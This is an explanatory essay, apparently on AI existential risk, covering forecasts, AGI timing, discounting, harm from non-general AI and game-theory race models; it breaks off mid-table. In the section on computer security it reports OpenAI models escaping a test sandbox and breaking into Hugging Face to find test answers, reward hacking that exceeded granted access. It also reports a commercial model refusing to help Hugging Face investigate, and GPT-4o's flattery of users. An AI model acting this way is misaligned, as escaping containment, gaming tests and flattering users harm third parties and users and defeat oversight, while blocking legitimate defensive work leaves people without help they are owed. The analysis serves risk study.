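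Nor did they disagree about when highly capable AI would arrive, at least on a scale of decades. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. That milestone is close to AGI, so in terms of the formula the two groups' values of p(t) add up to nearly the same total by 2100. The difference must lie mostly in d(t). Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival gives a danger on arrival of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. (This is only a rough guide, because it ignores weaker systems and the medians may come from different people.)

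The sceptics gave much later dates than the concerned group for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. Their median was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that machines would take longer to master the physical world than thinking. Others thought that society might choose not to use the technology widely. So a person can expect something like AGI this century and still think it could not overpower humanity until several hundred years later.

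The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
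| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The wider question included less severe harms as well as a longer period, so the closer estimates do not show that the two sides see about the same danger and disagree only about its date. In the table, the concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of harms while keeping the year at 2100 cuts the ratio to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years then cuts it to about 1.3. Measured by ratios, including less severe harms narrowed the gap more than extending the period did.

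The gap changes differently when measured in percentage points. It starts at about 20 points, grows to 27 with the wider set of harms, and shrinks to 10 only with the longer period. Both measures are legitimate, and together they suggest that the sceptics expect much of the harm to come late and much of it to fall short of ending humanity. For one outcome, a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was higher than the other group's, at 4% against 2%.

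Each side had only eleven people, so one or two unusual answers could move its median. The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. Nobody alive today will be able to check a forecast for 3023. The collaboration is better evidence about how the disagreement is structured than about how large the risk is.

The two groups' short-term record is easier to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined 38 resolved questions out of the 172 in the 2022 tournament. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the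 International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

AI researchers outside the tournament made forecasting errors at least as large. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

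Yet across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had no clear relation to a person's estimate of existential risk. The results give good reason to distrust the sceptics' sense of how fast AI improves, but correcting for this would mostly change p(t). A sceptic who puts the danger on arrival at 0.13% could move AGI from 2080 to 2030 and still have almost the same total risk by 2100. The total would change only if an earlier AGI were also more dangerous.

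### How timing changes the danger

Ana and Ben assumed that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but experts do not seem to believe that. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The panel's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were:

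| Scenario for 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The difference by 2030 is unsurprising, because slow progress wouldn't have produced the more dangerous AI by then. The fivefold difference by 2100 is more informative. If AGI were equally dangerous in both scenarios, and weaker systems added little risk, AGI would have to be at least five times as likely to arrive by 2100 in the rapid scenario, so its chance of arriving by then after slow progress could be at most 20%. That is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Slow progress up to 2030 would lower that figure, but probably not to 20%. The experts therefore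 seem to think that a faster arrival is more dangerous in itself, and many explained in their comments that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

AI models' forecasts follow the same pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a group of four leading models put the chance of a comparable catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.47%. Each model's estimate rose by a factor of about 1.4 when it was conditional on capabilities reaching the upper quarter of that model's own forecast for the next six months. This is weak support because the models learned from the same human debate.

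The panel's scenarios also combine an early date with fast progress, but either can occur without the other. If AI stagnated for forty years and then advanced to AGI within months, the world would have had plenty of time to prepare but little warning.

#### Preparation

A later AGI may be safer mainly because researchers would have longer to learn how to control it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this benefit against a drawback of waiting. A safe superintelligence could reduce most other threats, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed for longer to technologies such as engineered organisms and molecular machines. By this argument, delay tends to reduce the total danger if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase the total if AI accounts for a small share. Waiting also prolongs exposure to AI systems short of AGI, so L(T) may grow while d(t) shrinks.

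More time before AGI helps only if people can prepare for something they have not yet seen. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, by a policy researcher then at OpenAI, questions whether they can. The researcher and several colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this did not help them prepare very much. People still had to analyse each system once it existed, including risks nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations as they went. If AGI is similar, knowing about it twenty years ahead would help less than spending those years working on systems that increasingly resemble it.

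#### More actors and cheaper computing

A later date also gives more countries and companies time to catch up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that AI is more likely to seize control if AGI comes soon, and that a later date would bring more resources and better understanding to the problem. But it adds that authoritarian countries would probably control more of the future if AGI came later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* says that by then, Chinese companies may have overtaken Western ones and China may produce advanced chips at home.

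However, having more actors is not necessarily worse. The same essay says that AI might help more groups make biological weapons but might also strengthen defences against them, and it tentatively concludes that the wider spread of AI will be good on balance. Its concern about China is mostly about who would shape the world after AGI, which the risk formula does not measure.

Computing power would also be cheaper, so groups that couldn't afford to build AGI today might be able to build it later. AGI could also arrive more abruptly if researchers stop improving their models while the supply of chips keeps growing. They would then have a stock of unused computing power, known as an overhang, and could make very fast progress when they started again.

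Two recent models of deliberate delay make the trade-offs more precise, although they cover the last months before very powerful AI rather than decades. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on making AI more capable and 5% on making it safe, and the critical period lasts 18 months. A laboratory that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. The delay reduces risk only if the first effect is larger than the second.

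*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a pause from which nobody learns anything, which makes delay harder to justify. If computing power stayed fixed, such a pause could only add risk, because the laboratory would keep its existing model for longer. If computing power grows during the pause, the laboratory later passes through the more dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed at each. In the paper's model, the two effects balance if the pause starts at month 12.8. Starting earlier lowers the risk, and starting later raises it.

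That result depends on danger rising at most in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, faster development after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit. The expert panel's comments about speed give some reason to take that possibility seriously.

#### Complacency

People may not use the extra time to prepare. A government that has heard warnings for thirty years without seeing a disaster could reasonably, but wrongly, decide to spend its money elsewhere. Three concerned forecasters became more hopeful after GPT-4 because it had made people pay attention. A startling advance that comes early might lead to more preparation than decades without one, though three people's reasons in 2023 are weak evidence for that.

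#### The example again

Some of these effects would lower Ben's estimate and others would raise it. If preparation halved the danger of AGI from 20% to 10% whenever it arrived, his estimate of the risk from AGI by 2100 would be 80% × 10%, or 8%. But preparation is unlikely to help much if AGI comes in the next few years. If it halved the danger only for AGI arriving after 2035, his estimate would be (10% × 20%) + (70% × 10%), or 9%. If proliferation and complacency instead raised the danger of AGI arriving after 2035 to 30%, his estimate would be 23%.

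| Danger if AGI arrives after 2035 | Ben's risk from AGI by 2100 | With weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 22% |
| 20% | 16% | 28% |
| 30% | 23% | 34% |

Halving the danger on arrival is a large achievement, but it still leaves Ben with more than half of the 16% risk that Ana faces by 2035. A distant date helps only as much as the preparation people do before it. To bring Ben's risk from AGI by 2100 down to 4%, that preparation would have to cut the danger of a late arrival from 20% to less than 3%.

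### Whether distant harms should count for less

Someone might accept this arithmetic and still argue that a catastrophe in 2080 deserves much less weight than one in 2030. People discount the future, or give it less weight, for two reasons, and only one depends on evidence.

Uncertainty is a good reason to discount distant harms, because they are harder to predict and something may prevent them. But the formula already includes the chance that AGI never arrives and the chance that it turns out safe. Reducing a calculated risk of 16% because "nobody knows whether AGI will happen" counts the same doubt twice. A person who is unsure about the date should also give some probability to an early one, as Ben does.

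The formula leaves out an important doubt about whether anything done now would still matter. A law that governments pass in 2027 could be obsolete by 2080. That is a reason to expect less from a particular law, and perhaps to prefer measures that last or that people can revise, but it does not make the danger smaller.

The other reason is pure time preference, or caring less about a harm simply because it is later, even if it is certain to happen. With a yearly rate r, a harm n years away has a weight of 1/(1 + r)^n. At 3% a year, a death in 2100 has about 11% of the weight of a death today, so saving one person now would be better than saving eight people then. One death now would outweigh more than 250,000 deaths in 2450, the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans. If we discounted only for a 0.2% yearly chance that humanity won't survive, a death in 2100 would keep 86% of its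 weight.

Discount rates of around 3% seem natural because people use them for money. Money can earn interest, and people in the future may be richer and need it less, but neither fact makes dying in 2100 less bad for the person who dies. Many of the people affected are also close to us in time, since a child born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100.

Even someone who discounts future harm at 3% a year cannot dismiss Ben's estimate. He puts the risk from AGI at 2% by 2035 and a further 14% by 2100. If all of that 14% fell in 2065, it would count as about 4.4% today, and adding the earlier 2% would still give more than 6%.

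Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers a different argument against giving distant dangers priority. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive would otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might save many of them, so delay also risks lives. The paper's models allow for temporal discounting and progress in safety, and they suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead* that arguing for acceleration in present circumstances is "abhorrent".

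Bostrom weighs the risk against a benefit without claiming that the risk is low, and he counts only the interests of people who already exist. To someone who also cares about later generations, extinction is far worse, because it would prevent all of those lives. Bostrom acknowledges at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the question of which timing would minimise existential risk for its own sake. His result therefore cannot show which date would be best overall.

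Discounting future harm does little to reduce the weight of near-term danger, whatever the rate. In the example, Ben gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, but his total risk by then is nearly 4%, and almost half of that comes from systems that are not AGI.

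## How AI can do serious harm without being general

Ana and Ben's example assumed a yearly risk from weaker systems without explaining where it comes from. Systems that fall well short of AGI could do great damage in large part because their abilities are uneven. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, since they attempt many kinds of task, but they are much better at some than at others.

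### Power and access

Marcus wrote *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023, just after signing the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A colleague had asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus replied that he still thought language models had little to do with AGI. In the near term, he worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has a great many users and wide access to the outside world.

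Marcus argued that people of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, so the critical variable is often "not intelligence but power", usually in the form of access. One idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Language models had done little harm when few people outside laboratories knew about them, but criminals had now heard of them and companies were connecting them to other software. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to do this. Marcus thought that terrorism and mass propaganda, both helped by AI, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19, though he didn't claim to know how likely this was.

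The harm a mediocre AI system can do depends on how much access people give it and whether it can get more for itself. The example of a chatbot with nuclear codes shows that a system with unlimited access can be dangerous without great intelligence. It doesn't show that such access is likely, since governments guard the codes closely and nobody was proposing to give them to a chatbot.

### Four factors

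Marcus's "power" is easier to examine in parts:

- **Skill** in one dangerous field, such as finding flaws in software. The system can be poor at everything else.
- **Access** to computer systems, or to people who will act on what it tells them.
- **Scale**, meaning how many people use the system or how many actions it can take.
- **Weak defences** on the part of whoever might suffer the harm.

These factors combine more like a product than a sum. A model with expert knowledge of viruses can do little harm if none of its users can get into a laboratory. But a large value for one factor can make up for a small value for another, as with the idiot and the codes.

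It is easy to underestimate how much harm rare failures can do when many people use an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025. If one in 100,000 of those users received seriously harmful advice in a given week, that would be 7,000 people. If developers then halved the failure rate while the number of users tripled, the figure would rise to 10,500, so a system can do more harm even as it becomes more reliable.

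Evidence that AI can do harm without being general comes in two kinds, which people often confuse. Measured harm is documented damage that has already happened. Demonstrated capability is what a system has done in a test, or what researchers have done with it. Many small-scale harms have been measured. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased lending decisions, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The evidence for much larger harms is mostly demonstrated capability.

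### Computer security

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of a server without having an account on it. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026).

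The models were skilled at reading code and working out how it could fail. Access was no obstacle, because anyone can read PHP's code and most web servers accept connections from strangers. Most of the web was at risk. The defences were weak partly because a small team maintains software on which a large part of the world depends. Members of that team had known about the bug for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

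All four factors were therefore high, but the measured harm was modest. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their own sites. These were precautions, and Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) warns against treating them as evidence of a break-in. Attackers succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but by 26 October there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December Irei was asking whether the whole response had been an overreaction.

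AI also helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks, and anyone with a similar model could do the same against a server whose owner was slow to install the fix. The episode could still count in AI's favour, because AI did not create the flaws and OpenAI said that using it had exposed them before attackers found them. OpenAI sells the models, however, so it has a reason to present the episode that way. Whether AI's skill at finding and exploiting flaws does more good than harm depends mainly on how quickly people repair their systems, which has little to do with AI.

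Some attackers are already using such models. Hackers allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in cyberattacks in late 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, cites the case in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* as evidence that efforts to reduce the risk are lagging behind the models' usefulness to hackers.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could break into computer systems, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models were looking for the answers to the test.

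The models in this case were highly skilled. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days. When Hugging Face asked a closed commercial model to help it investigate, the model refused because of a safeguard meant to stop attackers, which slowed the company down. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

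In 2023, Marcus treated access as something that careless people give to an AI system, separate from the system's intelligence. The models in this case started with very little access and used their skill to get more, which nobody had granted them. If this becomes common, intelligence will matter more than Marcus allowed, and withholding access will be a less reliable way to keep a capable system safe.

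The damage was real but limited. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI found only a few other cases in which its models had used outside accounts without permission. OpenAI at first treated the intrusion as a security failure. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. It also attributed the break-in mainly to a research model that it never planned to release. The incident is therefore good evidence about what the best models can do without safeguards, but weaker evidence about the products people were using at the time.

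### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is almost the reverse, with high test scores but no known attack. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. That was a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the models would provide such help.

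The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together imitate making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

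This result is less reassuring than it looks because the trial, with nine successes in total, could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the range around that estimate also included no effect. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

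*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the models often gave bad advice. This is a simpler problem than the one some readers saw in the trial, which they took as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. For one task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, which raises the success rate at the bench to 41%.

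The higher figure probably overstates somewhat what novices can do, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. Still, it suggests that the quality of the models was part of the barrier, and models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. In October the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with 2026 models, which would provide the most relevant figure.

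Of the four factors, access limits this danger the most, because a model can only give advice, and the person it advises still needs equipment, materials and a place to work. Scale matters because a single success among millions of users could be a disaster. Major developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but one survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

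Trials with novices also leave out people who already have a laboratory. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Much legitimate research would also fit that description. But experts need less help than novices, and no public trial has measured how much a model adds to what an expert can do.

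### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, need hardly any dangerous skill to do harm. They have to be fluent and agreeable, and they talk to users, who are often lonely, in private and at any hour. Tens of millions of people use them, and a small share show signs of becoming lonelier and withdrawing from other people, according to Bengio and colleagues. A user's main defence is the judgement of friends and family, who usually cannot see the conversation.

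The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model notorious for flattering its users and agreeing with them. That tendency may have played a significant role in several suicides, according to Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*. The cause of a single death is very hard to establish, and unhappiness among users does not show that the chatbot caused it, because lonely and distressed people are more likely to seek one out. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot or not and following them for months.

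Harm to a small share of users still matters when an AI system has many users. If only 1% of 30 million users became seriously more isolated, that would be 300,000 people, and few of them would appear in a database of incidents.

| Case | Skill | Access | Scale | Defences | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | High | Open to anyone | Most of the web | Few maintainers | Precautionary shutdowns; no reports of mass attacks by 26 October |
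| Hugging Face | Very high | Taken by the models | Tens of thousands of actions | Safeguards reduced, slow detection | One break-in, which the victim contained |
| Biological weapons | High in tests, uneven in practice | Needs a person with a laboratory | One success could be enough | Patchy | No known attack |
| Companion chatbots | Low | Private and constant | Tens of millions of users | Few | Isolation in a small share; a possible role in several suicides |

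Measured harm does not rise with skill in these four cases. The chatbots have the least dangerous skill, but only their case has a possible link to deaths. This supports Marcus's view for harm that has already happened, but not for the worst harm that could happen, because a chatbot cannot start a pandemic however many people talk to it.

### Too weak to be AGI, too strong to be safe

Some people find it incoherent to say that an AI system could be very dangerous without being AGI. They argue that to carry out a catastrophic attack, a system would have to plan, recover from mistakes and cope with surprises. In their view, present models lack these abilities, and a system that had them would be AGI.

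Transformer replies that AI's skill is jagged, or uneven across fields. If it keeps improving this way, the first dangers to a whole society should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in every other. As Transformer puts it, "A toddler with a gun can still be deadly." The Hugging Face incident fits this description well. The models broke into a well-defended company, which few people could do. But they did it to cheat on a test, which showed very poor judgement about what the test was for.

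People can also supply the abilities a model lacks. A criminal who can plan but can't write code needs only a model that can write code. A model can also do harm through incompetence, for example by giving a patient the wrong dose.

Unreliable AI can also be dangerous because attackers can tolerate more failures than ordinary users can. A company would not build a product on technology that works only 5% of the time, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts at that success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50).

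That calculation assumes that attempts are easy to repeat, and the objection is stronger when they aren't. Each attempt at making a biological weapon takes months, costs money and risks attracting the police. It also has many steps, and a plan with 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time works only 12% of the time. The more physical steps a harm needs, and the fewer chances there are to try again, the closer a system must come to general competence before it can do that harm alone. The objection is therefore weak against the claim that a system well short of AGI could carry out theft or sabotage, or harm individual users. It is much stronger against the claim that such a system could wipe out humanity by its own efforts. Marcus himself makes a similar complaint about predictions of extinction.

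### Small harms that add up

Weaker AI systems may be able to cause an existential catastrophe without any single overwhelming attack. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is that one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, ends humanity or its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up slowly as many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, interact and wear down a society's ability to cope, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

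Grey and Segerie use the same distinction for what they call systemic risks. These risks include the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power and a growing dependence on machines for thinking. None of them requires any particular AI system to misbehave, so testing models one at a time would not reveal them.

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that AI adds h points of damage to a society each year, and that the society repairs a fraction r of its existing damage in the same time. If D is the damage this year, then next year it is:

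D × (1 − r) + h

The damage levels off at h/r, where h is the new harm added each year and r is the share of existing damage repaired each year. At that level, repairs cancel the new harm. With 3 new points a year and repairs of 20%, the damage levels off at 15 points. With repairs of only 5%, it would level off at 60. If a society collapses at 50 points, it can survive this yearly harm indefinitely at the 20% repair rate, but would collapse after about 35 years at the 5% rate.

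These numbers are invented, but they show that a long list of present harms does not establish an accumulative risk. Societies constantly suffer harms and mostly repair them. The argument holds only if AI weakens the repair process, for example by leaving people unable to agree on what has gone wrong, or by making officials depend on the systems they are supposed to check. That is plausible, and some early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. But nobody has measured such an effect on a whole society, and in the PHP episode the repairs began quickly.

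The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, has the least support. Grey and Segerie cite the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe, as a catastrophe that allowed recovery. Someone who thinks AI-driven decline would be different has to explain what would prevent people from rebuilding over the following thousand years. A permanent dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone is one possible explanation, though it would probably need far better systems than today's. The accumulative argument is a good reason to add up small harms rather than dismiss them one by one, but it is not yet much reason to expect them to end in an existential catastrophe.

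### Harms that did not arrive on schedule

Sceptics of these warnings have been right several times, most clearly about election disinformation. Marcus stressed misinformation in 2023, and for years many others feared that large amounts of convincing fake text and video would decide elections. Bengio and colleagues found that in experiments AI-written material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written material. They also found that real-world manipulation had been documented by the end of 2025 but was "not yet widespread". It therefore probably did not decide many elections, though an effect too small to isolate could still have decided a very close one.

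The four factors may explain why the prediction failed. AI had the skill, and using it at scale was inexpensive, but voters' attention was hard to get and their defences were better than expected. Most people already have political loyalties and other sources of news, and lies written by hand were already plentiful. Ukraine went on fighting even though a fake video of its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announcing a surrender became one of the most famous deepfakes of the war.

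Mass unemployment has not arrived either. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, although demand for junior workers had begun to fall in some occupations, such as writing. A major AI-enabled terrorist attack is also still hypothetical, which is partly why predictions about it are useful. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack might happen.

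This is a reason to discount claims that predict a disaster from a test result alone. How much to discount them depends on how often people expected the disaster to happen. If an event had a 50% chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing none between March 2023 and December 2026 would be only about 8%, so its absence would be strong evidence against that estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast for a deadly or very costly AI-driven event works out at only about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such event in the same period would be 86%, so its absence would be almost no evidence against the forecast. The sceptics' case is much stronger for disinformation than for pandemics because elections take place somewhere every few weeks, which gives many more chances to observe any harm.

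## How a race weakens safety, and when its length matters

How much harm an AI system does depends partly on how carefully its developers built it. The second premise of the argument for early regulation is that competition makes developers less careful. Game theorists have modeled this premise, and the best-known early model supports the view that the danger of AI can be judged separately from the date of AGI. A later model challenges that view, because in it the length of a race can determine whether safety rules help or hurt.

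### A race without a calendar

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions are therefore a handicap.
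4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues use enmity, or e, to measure how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

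The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. The average value of an extra win equals the team's safety level, because only a safe win has any value. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher. The gain is 0.01 × safety and the loss is 0.01 × ½, so they balance when safety is 0.5.

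Above that level, each team does better by cutting safety a little more. Both teams end up at 0.5, and the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The cuts gain neither team an advantage, since each has the same even chance of winning as if both had stayed completely safe.

With n teams, the formula is:

safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

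| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes winning more important. More teams usually add danger because each one is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. Information about capability can also add danger, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

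Extra teams can occasionally make a race safer. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

None of these formulas contains a date. Two teams with the same capabilities and enmity face the same risk whether the race ends in 2028 or 2128. A later date matters only if it changes one of the inputs, for example by giving more teams time to enter. Someone who thinks AGI is distant can therefore accept the whole model.

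However, the model by Armstrong and colleagues has no date for AGI's arrival partly because it leaves out everything that happens before a team wins. The teams choose a safety level once and earn nothing until one of them wins. A company that sells products for thirty years while it works towards AGI also has things to gain and lose during those years.

### A race in which length matters

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, added those years of work to the model. Their racers, which can be companies or countries, are competing for supremacy in some field of AI. Five quantities describe the race:

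- **W** is the number of rounds of development that a careful company needs to win.
- **B** is the prize for finishing first. Companies that finish together share it.
- **b** is the benefit from selling AI products in each round, which the companies also share.
- **c** is what a safe company pays for precautions in each round.
- **s** is the speed of a company that skips them, compared with 1 for a safe company. An unsafe company needs only W/s rounds.

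An unsafe company also risks losing everything it has earned in the race. In any round, customers may discover that it has cut corners and refuse to buy from it.

Han and colleagues modelled companies as a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculate the best strategy, and worked out which behaviour spreads. Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

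The published values are B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round (10,000/100), which is 25 times the benefit from sales. In a race of 1,000,000 rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and sales are worth 400 times as much.

#### The short race

Sales matter so little in the short race that we can ignore them. Two safe companies finish together and split the prize, so each averages 50 per round. Two unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time and average 75 per round if they avoid a setback. An unsafe company with a safe rival takes the whole prize, or 150 per round. If the risk of a setback is 60%, the average payoffs are:

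| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, they earn 30 each, instead of the 50 each they would earn if both were safe. A rule that made both companies safe would leave both better off.

Unsafe behaviour spreads against the companies' common interest when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies stay safe without a rule. Below 33%, Han and colleagues would let companies take the risk, because they consider the time saved worth more than the occasional setback. With five racers, the range in which rules help widens to 33–94%, because one unsafe company is enough to deprive the others of the prize.

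The lower limit comes from measuring payoffs per round. On that measure, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones if 75 × (1 − risk) is more than 50. In total, though, two safe companies win 5,000 each from the prize, and two unsafe companies always expect less. The case for letting companies take small risks therefore assumes that finishing early is very valuable in itself, as if each company could immediately start another race just as good.

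#### The long race

In the long race the prize hardly matters, and companies compete for sales. Suppose that the risk of a setback is 10%, and that customers have a 50% chance in each round of discovering that an unsafe company has cut corners. The payoffs per round are then:

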